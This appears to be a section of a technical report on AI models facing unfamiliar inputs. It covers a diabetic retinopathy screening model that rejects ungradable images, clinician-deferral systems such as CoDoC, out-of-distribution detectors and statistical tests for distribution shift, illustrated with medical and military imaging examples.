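In ordinary clinics, the model missed about 9 of every 100 patients with severe disease, while the specialists missed about 15. These scores leave out ungradable images, so they do not measure how many mistakes the refusals prevented. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, a figure that combines referrals for signs of disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images.

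To see how much the refused images matter, suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have severe disease, and the model refuses images from 200 patients regardless of their health. For the other 800, it has the sensitivity and specificity reported above.

| What happens to the 200 poor images | Patients with disease referred | Patients without it referred |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 patients travel | 93 | 213 |
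| A specialist can read half of them, and the other 100 patients travel | 93 | 123 |
| The model answers, as accurately as usual | 91 | 41 |
| The model answers, with 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity | 85 | 69 |

If the model would have done as well on the poor images as on the others, refusing them finds two more patients with disease but sends 172 more healthy people on a journey. If it would have done much worse, refusing them finds eight more patients and sends 144 more healthy people. In this example, having a specialist review the images remotely keeps the full medical benefit and avoids 90 of the unnecessary trips, assuming the specialist reads the images correctly. Clinics could find out which case applies to them by running a silent trial on the rejected images and comparing the model's answers with a specialist's examination.

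Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) states that the quality thresholds in this trial caused 8% to 39% of images to be rejected. It does not explain the range, which may reflect differences between clinics. If so, a hospital that tried the model only in its best-equipped clinic could have expected 8% of images to be rejected and been unprepared for 39% elsewhere.

### The program since the trial

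Google has continued to use the model outside Thailand, and its *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* says the model has screened more than 200,000 patients in clinics around the world. The article also advises developers to train on images of the quality they will meet in practice, which the Thai clinics had shown to be important.

On November 6, 2026, Thailand's Ministry of Public Health signed an agreement with the drug company Bayer that includes support for AI retinal screening. The aim is to expand screening from 2 million people to 4 million, according to a press release on the Thai news site Sanook (2026), which does not name the model. The ministry's medical department has also registered a study, *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*, which involves screening by AI and by health workers.

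If the system refused images from a fifth of 4 million patients as ungradable, specialists would have 800,000 cases to review, or 4,000 for each of the 200 retinal specialists counted in 2019. Better cameras and lighting might considerably reduce the number of ungradable images.

LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist follow-up. If immediate results are part of the reason, refusing an image, which delays the result, may also make patients less likely to get treatment.

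### A sharp image can still be unfamiliar

Google's quality check measures whether a photograph is clear enough to read, not whether it resembles the training data. The model had learned from clean scans, so a dim photograph in Thailand was both poor and unfamiliar. These two problems need different remedies. If blur has destroyed the detail, more training won't recover it, and the nurse needs to take another photograph. If the image is only darker than the training images, a model trained on dark images might read it well.

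A quality check would pass a sharp image even if it were unlike the training data. A new camera may render colors differently, or a patient may have a disease absent from training. According to Retinal Physician, nearly half the world's population has no representative retinal images in public datasets, and the color of the retina's background varies from person to person.

Performance on real patients varied widely in two large comparisons from the same review. Seven algorithms had sensitivities between 51% and 86% on images of 23,724 US veterans. Eight systems approved for use in Europe wrongly flagged 4.3% to 61.4% of London screening visits that showed no retinopathy. The comparisons show that approval is a weak guide to how a system will perform in a particular clinic, but neither separates poor images from unfamiliar ones.

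The same limit would apply to a vehicle detector trained on desert images. A blur check could reject frames from a dusty lens, but it would accept a sharp image of a tank in snow.

### Learning when to defer

A system can also learn from past cases when a doctor is likely to do better than the model. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, developed at Google and called CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow). CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic model without altering it. It receives only the model's confidence score for an image, then either accepts the model's answer or passes the case to a clinician.

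To learn the rule, CoDoC needs a set of past cases with three facts about each: the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. Take the scores low enough that the model answers "no disease". Deferring at such a score helps when the clinician catches a disease that the model would miss, and hurts when the clinician raises a false alarm. The advantage of deferring is:

advantage = λ · S − (1 − λ) · H

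Among all patients with the disease, S is the share who have this score and whom the clinician catches. Among all healthy patients, H is the share who have this score and whom the clinician wrongly flags. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity. CoDoC defers to the clinician wherever the advantage is positive. For scores at which the model predicts disease, the calculation instead compares the false alarms a clinician would remove with the cases a clinician would miss.

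Suppose λ is ½, and the clinician catches 60% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. A band of scores just below the model's threshold contains 10% of all cancers and 2% of healthy patients. The advantage of deferring to the clinician there is ½(6% − 0.2%) = 2.9 points, so CoDoC defers. A band of very low scores contains 1% of cancers and 50% of healthy patients. The advantage of deferring there is ½(0.6% − 5%) = −2.2 points, so CoDoC keeps the model's answer, even though the model will miss those cancers.

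With few past cases, these shares are noisy, and a rule can fit chance patterns in the data. CoDoC therefore smooths the shares across neighboring scores. Dvijotham and colleagues found that smoothing made little difference with large datasets but improved results on a small dataset with only 26 cancers.

They tested CoDoC on breast X-rays and on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity:

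| Test | CoDoC | Clinicians alone | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, UK (two readers) | 71.0%, 95.1% | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% |
| Breast cancer, new US site | 56.9%, 87.5% | 50.0%, 88.0% | 48.3%, 86.3% |
| Tuberculosis, third system | 89.2%, 67.7% | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% |
| Tuberculosis, fifth system | 91.8%, 71.7% | 89.4%, 62.4% | 92.8%, 69.1% |

The UK sensitivities look low partly because the test counted cancers that biopsies confirmed up to 39 months after the X-ray, including some that may not have been visible at the time. With a different setting, CoDoC found as many cancers as the usual UK process of two readers and an arbitrator. It would have recalled 41 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 48, and cut readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7.

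Deferral with CoDoC improved on three of the five commercial tuberculosis systems but not on the two strongest, one of which is in the last row. There, CoDoC raised specificity but lost some sensitivity. To see whether a better rule existed, the researchers allowed CoDoC up to ten separate bands of scores and fitted it to the test answers. Even with this unfair advantage, it gained almost nothing. When a model outperforms the available doctors at nearly every score, handing cases to them cannot improve accuracy much.

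### Whether the learned rule moved to new sites

The test at the new US site in the table most closely resembles a change of theater. The breast cancer model had not been trained on patients from that site, and it performed clearly worse there. With CoDoC, sensitivity was 6.9 points higher than that of the site's own radiologists, who would have needed to read fewer than half the cases. The gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 13.2 points.

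But Dvijotham and colleagues learned a new rule from 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers, rather than simply applying the UK rule at the new site. They also report that 40 local cases were enough for CoDoC to outperform both the model and the clinicians. At that site's cancer rate, 40 randomly chosen cases would contain less than one cancer on average, so the researchers presumably selected cases that included several. The result shows that a hospital can relearn the rule from few local cases, but it provides little evidence of how an old rule would perform at a new site.

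The rule carried over to UK radiologists whose opinions it had not learned from. Compared with each of them, it raised sensitivity by an average of 5.4 points and specificity by 0.9. However, they worked in the same screening program, so this tested the rule on new readers but not in a new place.

CoDoC cannot recognize unfamiliar images because it never receives the image, so it treats a familiar X-ray and an unfamiliar one the same way if they have the same score. A deferral rule learned under the old conditions would probably have accepted the confident wrong answers in the 2021 Air Force test. A rule learned from labeled examples of the new conditions could have sent those answers to an analyst, but someone would first have had to identify what was in the example images.

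All these results come from simulations on past cases, using opinions doctors had already recorded. Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as "hypothetical" when it announced the work. Doctors may behave differently when they know a computer has flagged a case as difficult, or when they see only the difficult cases.

At least one working screening program has since adopted deferral. *Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for diabetic macular edema detection* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes an evaluation by Nguyen and colleagues of a model that checks three-dimensional retinal scans for swelling caused by diabetes. The model's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity were all above 90%, and it flagged uncertain cases for a specialist to review. As in the Thai clinics, the usefulness of deferral depends on how many scans the model flags and how quickly a specialist can look at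 them.

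## Detecting a single unfamiliar image

CoDoC cannot recognize unfamiliar images. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is built to do this. It gives each image a score and flags the image if the score crosses a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold using familiar images alone, often so that 95% of them pass. The best detectors now flag most photographs of objects missing from a classifier's training data, but they are much less dependable when the object is familiar and only the conditions have changed, as with a tank in snow.

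### Five scores for a snow-covered tank

Suppose a classifier trained in the desert knows tanks, trucks and cars. For a typical desert tank, it computes raw scores of 9 for tank, 5 for truck and 4 for car. For a snow-covered tank, it computes 4, 0 and −1. (All the numbers for this tank are invented.)

The simplest measure of familiarity is the highest class probability:

s(x) = max_k p(class k | x)

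The gaps between the raw class scores are the same for both tanks, so softmax gives each 98% and the snow-covered tank passes as familiar. The check relies on the classifier spreading its probability more evenly when an image is strange.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also uses the size of the raw scores, z. It is called negative energy, and lower values suggest an unfamiliar image:

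−E(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The result is always close to the largest raw score, so the desert tank gets 9.0 and the snow-covered one 4.0. If 95% of desert images score above 6, the detector flags the tank in snow. This tends to work because training raises the right class's raw score on training images, and unfamiliar images often get less of that boost. In one real pair, softmax gave 1.00 to a familiar photograph and 0.99 to an unfamiliar one, while their negative energies were 11.2 and 7.1. Across six collections of unfamiliar images, the average share missed was 51% with softmax and 33% with energy, though energy had a lower AUROC than softmax on two of the six.

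Other scores use a network's features, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the raw scores. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, averaged the features f(x) of each class's training images to find a center, μ_c. They then measured the distance from a new image to the nearest center, adjusted for how widely the features normally vary (Σ). This is the Mahalanobis distance, given here in squared form:

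M(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Suppose the model uses only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 3 and 1. The tank center is at (10, 2) and the snow-covered tank is at (7, 5), 3 units away in each feature. Its score is 3²/3² + 3²/1² = 10. The second feature contributes 9 of the 10 points because a deviation of 3 is rare in that feature. If the features follow a bell curve, about 95% of training tanks score below 6, so the detector flags the snow-covered tank.

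In one test, Lee and colleagues detected 54.5% of unfamiliar images using this distance alone, compared with 32.5% using the highest class probability. They detected 96.4% after combining features from several layers and slightly altering each image before scoring it.

A class center is a poor summary if the training tanks form several separate clusters. The nearest-neighbor score avoids this by keeping the features of every training image. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, describe the steps. Software scales each list of features to length 1, then measures the distance from the new image to its *k*th nearest training image:

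d_k(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍k₎‖, where z(x) = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖

If the nearest training tank has features (8, 4), it is 0.16 away from the snow-covered tank after scaling. The detector flags the snow-covered tank if 99% of training images have a neighbor within, say, 0.05. With *k* = 1, one odd training image can keep the detector from flagging the snow-covered tank, and a larger *k* guards against this. Meyer and Pebesma's index for maps has the same weakness as *k* = 1.

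The last score measures disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Training forces them to give similar answers on familiar images but puts less constraint on their answers elsewhere. The disagreement is:

H(average of the networks' probabilities) − average of H(each network's probabilities)

H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when one class has a probability of 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. Leaving cars aside, suppose three of five networks give the snow-covered tank a 98% probability of being a tank, and the other two give it a 98% probability of being a truck. The average is 60% tank, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. Each network's own entropy is only 0.14 bits, and the disagreement is the difference, 0.83 bits, which is high. If all five networks had given a 60% probability of a tank, the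 disagreement would be zero, because they would all have rated the image as equally ambiguous. It would also be zero if all five had given the same wrong answer with equal confidence.

Four of the five scores flag the snow-covered tank as unfamiliar. But the classifier labeled it correctly, so discarding the answer would have been a mistake.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Detecting an image of an unknown class is a different task from detecting an image of a known class that the model will misclassify. If a classifier has no label for missile launchers, any label it gives one will be wrong, so flagging the image is always right. A tank in snow does have a correct label, and the classifier may choose it, in which case flagging the image is unnecessary.

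Even the standard tests differ on whether a detector should flag such a tank. OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, takes the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection as familiar. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes the benchmark's unfamiliar classes as either "near", meaning they resemble the familiar ones, or "far", meaning they do not. A harder "full-spectrum" version adds altered images of the familiar classes. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts these altered images as familiar, so flagging them is an error, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts some of the same images as unfamiliar and treats flagging them as correct.

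In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that a detector meant to prevent errors should be judged by the errors it catches. They remove the images with the lowest confidence scores, calculate the error rate on the rest, and average that rate over every possible threshold. The table gives this average as wrong answers per 1,000 images kept. The classifier is a vision transformer, trained on tissue slides in one row and on 100 classes of photographs in the others.

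| Test images | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Known classes, artificially degraded | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Known classes, new subtypes | 70.0 | 158 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| Unknown classes that resemble known ones | 238 | 219 |

Mahalanobis distance did better on the unknown classes but worse on everything else. On new subtypes, such as a type of tree absent from the training images, it missed more than twice as many errors. No method that Jaeger and colleagues tested beat class probability across the whole range of changes.

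A likely reason is that distance increases with any unusual feature, even one that has no effect on the answer. Snow may move a tank's features a long way without making it look more like a truck. Class probability is unaffected by such a move and falls when the two classes become hard to tell apart.

Rounding can also make the simple score less useful. A computer can round a probability very close to 1 to exactly 1, and images with the same score cannot be ranked against each other. In one test at 16-bit precision, the scores of 92% of images rounded to 1, and the chance that a correct answer ranked above a wrong one fell to 69%, from 95% at 64-bit precision. A drone that runs its model at low precision to save power could lose much of its warning signal this way, although computing the final step at higher precision would fix the problem.

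### Tests on radar images

Rainey and colleagues, who work mostly at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, show the same problem with radar images of vehicles. They trained networks on simulated images covered in heavy random noise, because the noise helped the networks recognize real vehicles. They then applied the nearest-neighbor score with a threshold meant to flag 1% of familiar images. The ranges below cover four networks:

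| Test images | Share flagged | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the same noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, similar radar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, much steeper radar angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Household objects or random noise | 100% | no correct answer on the list |

The detector flagged every image that had nothing to do with vehicles. It also flagged most of the clean simulated images for three of the four networks, though the networks identified nearly all of those correctly. For one network, rejecting the flagged images would have discarded 1,135 correct answers to avoid 103 wrong ones.

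On real images from similar angles, the flags did give some indication of which answers were wrong. The most accurate network was right on 78% of flagged images and 92% of the others. Refusing the flagged images would have removed 96 of its 172 errors, along with 336 correct answers. That could be reasonable if an analyst had time to look at a third of the images.

At the steeper angle, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate. An operator would have seen almost the same alarm rate from a network right 81% of the time and one right 26% of the time. This part of the test used only 114 images of two vehicle types, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

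Other radar studies test mainly for unknown objects. *GEPC* (2026) treats empty sea as familiar and any patch containing a ship as unfamiliar. A detector that scores well on this test can help find ships, but its score does not show whether a ship classifier would work on a different sea. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) trained classifiers on seven MSTAR vehicles and tested them on several kinds of unfamiliar image, including MSTAR vehicles held out of training. More training examples per vehicle considerably improved detection of the held-out vehicles but made little difference for the other kinds. Good detection of one kind of unfamiliar image is therefore weak evidence that a system will detect another.

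### Confidence as conditions worsen

Ideally, a model's confidence would fall as much as its accuracy does. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. Calibration got worse as the distortion increased for every method they tested.

One common method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a constant that engineers choose using familiar images. It worked well on those images and on mildly distorted ones, but failed as the distortion grew. It cannot flag the snow-covered tank as unfamiliar, because dividing the scores by 2 lowers the highest probability from 98% to 82% for both that tank and the desert tank. In a test on advertising data, temperature scaling made the probabilities worse.

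Ensembles held up best on photographs, text and advertising data. Five networks gave most of the benefit but required about five times the computation of one. Doubling the size of a single network did not give the same benefit. A different method did best on handwritten digits, so the ranking of methods depended on the data.

Bad conditions also make unknown objects harder to recognize as unfamiliar. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested detectors on images at the most severe level of distortion. The average AUROC was 0.63 for class probability and 0.68 for energy, where 0.5 is guessing. At a threshold that passed 95% of familiar images, class probability missed 85% of the unfamiliar ones and energy missed 80%. A detector that flags a new type of launcher on a clear day may miss it in a snowstorm.

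### Vision-language models as detectors

Some of the best recent results come from vision-language models such as CLIP. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that these models place images and text in a shared feature space, so an image of a tank lies near the word "tank". Engineers can build a detector from a list of class names, without training images of their own.

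Many of these detectors also use negative labels, which are words for things outside the list. The usual score is the known labels' share of the total similarity:

score = Σ_known exp(sim/τ) / [Σ_known exp(sim/τ) + Σ_negative exp(sim/τ)]

Here "sim" is the similarity between the image and a label, and τ is a constant that magnifies small differences. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets τ to 0.01 and uses 10,000 negative labels. Suppose the snow-covered tank has a similarity of 0.27 to "tank" and 0.29 to the negative label "snowdrift", and the other labels have little effect on the score. The score is then 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%, so the detector would probably flag the image because of its background.

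The choice of negative labels also affects which objects a detector can catch. *NegAS* (2026) generates candidates with a language model and keeps those least similar to the known classes, discarding words such as "school bus" to avoid overlap. Excluding similar labels reduces false alarms on known vehicles, but could leave the detector with no good label for an unknown vehicle that resembles them.

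*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.950 with ImageNet as the familiar collection. At the usual 95% threshold, its detector still missed 21.6% of unfamiliar images. The miss rate ranged from 1% for iNaturalist, a nature collection, to 38% for close-up photographs of textures.

These results come from ordinary photographs of unknown classes and may not carry over to military sensors. Shaya mentions early tests in which CLIP and a radar version of it, both used without further training, did far worse on MSTAR than networks trained for the task. Features that cannot separate one vehicle from another are unlikely to reveal that a vehicle is new.

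### Objections in principle

Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common kind of network can become almost certain of its answer arbitrarily far from its training data. In these networks, each raw score consists of straight-line pieces. As an input moves in one direction, it eventually stays on a single piece, where every raw score changes at a constant rate. The gap between the top score and the others then usually grows without limit, so the highest softmax probability approaches 100%. Energy may not help, because the top raw score can keep growing too.

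The proof shows that a model's confidence does not necessarily fall as images get further from the training data. It does not show that a model will assign high confidence to images of snow, because pixel values have a maximum and no camera can produce an image arbitrarily far from the training images. Hein and colleagues also proposed a training method that reduces confidence far from the training data.

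In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Zhen Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that, in general, no method that learns only from familiar images can come close to the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar image. One reason is that the two groups can overlap. For example, a blurry shape could be a familiar truck or an unfamiliar launcher. The best decision depends on how common launchers are, which can't be learned from pictures of trucks. The paper also identifies restricted settings in which learning is possible, so the result is a reason to specify what a detector must catch.

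*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest criticism, which is that neither class probability nor feature distance measures whether an image came from a different source. Class probability measures the model's uncertainty about which label to choose, and feature distance measures whether an image has unusual features. A network can learn to separate cats from trucks and airplanes without learning what separates cats from dogs. When Li and colleagues showed such a network dogs, Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

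Larger models reduce this problem slowly. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector would have. Even with features from a very large version of DINOv2, its AUROC on a hard test stayed below 0.95. Real detectors did worse, partly because they had no way to identify the most useful features. Selecting those features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average, but the best features for one collection of unfamiliar images were often bad for another.

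They also found problems with the usual remedies:

- Disagreement within an ensemble reflects a shortage of training data. As familiar data accumulates, the networks can come to agree about unfamiliar images as well.
- An extra "unknown" class works only for unknowns like those in training. A network that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers recognized bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice.
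- Training a network to be unsure about a large set of outside images improved detection of most unknown classes. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered images of known classes.

The loss of accuracy on altered images matters most for a change of theater, because engineers want a network to recognize a tank whether or not it is covered in snow. But the less snow affects a network's features, the harder it is to detect snow from them. A separate model trained to recognize the scene could avoid this conflict.

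Li and colleagues' criticism is weaker if the aim is to catch errors. An image containing both a tank and a truck may come from the training distribution, yet a classifier is quite likely to mislabel it. Uncertainty about the label helps catch such errors, which fits Jaeger and colleagues' finding that class probability is hard to outperform. Label uncertainty still fails when a model is confidently wrong, as in the 2021 Air Force test.

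Ahmed and Courville, whom Rainey and colleagues cite, consider only unknown classes relevant to OOD detection, since a good classifier should cope with changed conditions. Rainey and colleagues answer that such classifiers do not seem to exist yet. Their results partly support both views, because the networks performed well when the noise was missing but mostly poorly at the steeper angle, and the detector flagged both changes.

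### How often an alarm is right

As with rare targets, most alarms are false when unfamiliar images are rare, even if the detector is good. Suppose it flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 10% of familiar ones, and 1% of images are unfamiliar. Out of 10,000 images, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 990 of the 9,900 familiar ones. The share of alarms that are right is:

95 / (95 + 990) = 9%

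At 30 frames a second, a drone records 10,000 frames in under six minutes. An analyst who checked every alarm would have to look at 1,085 frames, although software could group the ones that show the same object.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more unfamiliar images. The CLIP detector from *Debiased Negative Mining* flags 5% of familiar images and catches about 78% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of images were unfamiliar, about 14% of its alarms would be right. For half its alarms to be right while it still caught 78%, it could flag no more than 0.8% of familiar images.

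If the system moves to a theater where half the images are unfamiliar, 90% of the detector's alarms are correct, up from 9%, and it flags 52.5% of all images, up from about 11%. An operator who had learned to ignore the alarms in the old theater might keep ignoring them, but software that counted them over a few hundred images would detect the increase.

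## Detecting an unfamiliar setting from many images

A change of theater affects many images at once, so software can detect it from a stream of images even when no single image is conclusive. Suppose an OOD detector flags 5% of images in familiar conditions ("at home") and 12% in a new theater ("abroad"). One flagged image is weak evidence of a move, because the detector flags some images in both places. Over *n* images abroad, the average excess over the number of flags expected at home, in standard deviations, is:

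z = (0.12 − 0.05)n / √(0.05 × 0.95 × n) ≈ 0.32√n

The excess is about 1.4 standard deviations after 20 images, which could easily happen by chance, and 3.2 after 100, which rarely would. If the software raises an alarm at 10 or more flags in 100 images, it gives a false alarm on 2.8% of batches at home and detects the move in 77% of batches abroad. With batches of 20 and a cutoff of four flags, the false alarm rate is 1.6%, but the software detects the move in only 21% of batches abroad.

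These figures assume that the images are independent, and video frames are not. At 30 frames a second, 100 frames last about three seconds and may all show the same truck. For clips of *m* frames whose scores have a correlation of ρ, a standard correction is:

effective number of images = number of frames / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the frames in a clip have a correlation of 0.5, a ten-second clip of 300 frames provides about as much information as two independent images. Collecting the equivalent of 100 independent images would take 50 clips of different scenes, or more than eight minutes of video. Software that treated every frame as independent could raise an alarm because one unusual truck appeared in many frames. Even separate clips from the same day share its weather, so the software can mistake a foggy morning in a familiar theater for a new theater.

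### Comparing the network's outputs

Counting flags uses only one yes-or-no fact about each image. A two-sample test compares whole distributions, and Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, found that a classifier's own probabilities were the best thing to compare. Their test works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on home images that it did not train on, and store the probability it gives to each class.
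2. Do the same for a batch of new images.
3. For each class, find the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 30% of home images and 55% of new ones get a tank probability below 0.5, the gap at that point is 25 percentage points.
4. Calculate how likely chance is to produce a gap that large.
5. Report a shift if any class's result is below 5% divided by the number of classes. With ten classes, the limit is 0.5%.

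The division in the last step keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%, since ten separate tests give chance ten opportunities. The researchers tried the method on handwritten digits and small photographs, which they altered by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. It detected the following shares of shifts:

| New images | Small shifts | Medium shifts | Large shifts |
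|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

These averages include cases in which only a tenth of the images had changed, which makes the shift harder to detect. Label shift was also hard to detect. When the researchers removed some images of one class, the test detected the change 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

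Another common approach is to train a second classifier to tell home images from new ones, then check whether it does better than guessing on images held back from its training. With 100 images, this approach detected 21% of all the shifts, while the test on the original classifier's outputs detected 47%. The second classifier needs a lot of data to learn the difference.

Rabanser and colleagues assumed that the images were independent and left streams of similar images as an open problem. Their test also detects harmless changes. In one experiment, the home images showed 100 objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other. The test detected a clear shift, but the classifier was still accurate. With enough images, a good two-sample test will detect almost any difference, including a slightly different shade of sand.

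To judge whether a shift is harmful, the researchers suggest having a person label the new images that least resemble the home images, then checking the model's answers against those labels. This takes far fewer labels than checking the whole batch. But because the sample is deliberately unusual, the model may be less accurate on it than on the batch as a whole.

### Looking only for harmful changes

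*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) describes a way to detect harmful changes in the images without labels for the new ones. The method, called the Detectron, trains a new classifier to give the right answers on the original training data and to disagree with the deployed model on the new images. Disagreeing is hard on familiar images, because the training data largely determine the answers, but easier on unfamiliar ones, where the new classifier can change its answers with little loss of accuracy on the training data.

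The method gives each new image a weight of 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of new images. With 20 images, disagreeing with the model on all of them adds 20/21 of a point to the new classifier's score, less than the one point for a single correct training image. Training therefore favors classifying the training images correctly over disagreeing on new ones. The method trains up to five classifiers in sequence, each targeting the new images where the earlier ones still agreed with the model. The software repeats this process on 100 batches of home images and raises an alarm if the new batch produces more disagreement than 95% of them.

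The table compares a version of the Detectron that measures how uncertain the combined classifiers are with the test on model outputs. Each cell gives the Detectron's detection rate, then the output test's, both at a 5% false alarm rate:

| New data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 97%, 16% | 100%, 38% | 100%, 87% |
| Heart patients' records from other hospitals | 45%, 13% | 88%, 22% | 100%, 46% |
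| A newly collected set of small photographs | 35%, 7% | 56%, 5% | 92%, 12% |

On tissue slides, the Detectron's advantage is mainly that it needs fewer images, since the output test does nearly as well with 50. The images were sampled at random, so ten consecutive video frames would not work as well. The Detectron also needs the original training data and enough computing power to train several classifiers, which a small drone is unlikely to have. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposes a different training formula for problems with more than two classes.

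*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, D3M, that avoids retraining. The network's last layer produces a range of plausible raw scores for each image. The software draws many sets of answers from these ranges and finds the set that differs most from the network's usual answers. For example, it raises an alarm if that set differs on 12% of new images and the figure at home almost never exceeds 8%. The method needs no training data after deployment and little computation, so it could run on a drone. Its weakness is that the sets of answers tend to be alike, because only the last layer varies. The researchers add randomness to spread them out.

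Both methods measure how far the training data leave an answer open. Like ensembles, they miss errors that every plausible classifier shares.

With true labels, software can directly measure whether a model's error rate has risen. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) calculate a cautious upper limit on the error rate at home and a cautious lower limit on the error rate abroad. They raise an alarm when the lower limit abroad exceeds the upper limit at home by more than a chosen tolerance. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate on 1,000 home images, and uncertainty raises the upper limit to 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the alarm sounds once the error rate abroad is almost certainly above 17.5%.

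One of their experiments shows that how a changed image looks to a person is a poor guide to how much the change harms a network. They blurred handwritten digits, drew zigzags over them or shifted them within the frame. Only shifting consistently harmed the network, although it looks the least harmful to a person. In another experiment, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently did enough harm to trigger an alarm.

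The labels can arrive late, but someone must supply them. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* explains that labeling radar echoes usually requires manual checks, evidence from several sources or later analysis, because uncooperative targets do not report their positions.

### Testing continuously without constant false alarms

Repeating an ordinary test also makes false alarms more likely. If software tests a fresh batch every hour with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Making each test stricter solves this but delays detection of real changes.

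A conformal test martingale is a running test designed for this situation. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain it as a series of bets. The software gives each new image a strangeness score and calculates *p*, the share of stored home scores that are at least as high. If nothing has changed, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that *p* will be low, which multiplies the gambler's money each time by:

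1 + (0.5 − p)

A *p* of 0.1 multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4, and a *p* of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. In familiar conditions, gains and losses balance on average, so the gambler cannot expect to get richer. Ville's inequality shows that the chance of the gambler's initial $1 ever reaching *c* dollars in these conditions is at most 1/*c*. An alarm set at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the test runs. If every image from a new theater had a *p* of 0.1, the gambler would pass $100 after 14 images.

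The guarantee holds only if the order of the home images doesn't matter, but in video it does. A video camera can record fourteen frames of one odd truck in less than half a second, so the software should use only one frame per object or scene.

An ordinary martingale of this kind also raises alarms over harmless changes. WATCH is designed to avoid this by running two tests. The first examines only the inputs, and when it detects a change, the software starts giving more weight to home examples that resemble the new inputs. The second also uses the correct answers, and it raises an alarm if the new cases still look unusual after this adjustment. If both tests detect a change, the inputs have probably moved too far from the home data, whereas if only the second does, the likely cause is concept shift.

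Prinster and colleagues tested how quickly WATCH detected concept shift in data on medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors. WATCH and the ordinary martingale took an average of 115 to 192 cases to detect the shift, compared with 475 to 813 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method with the same 1% limit on false alarms. On small photographs, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm over slight brightening that affected fewer than half the images, while WATCH raised one only when the change was severe and affected 70% of them.

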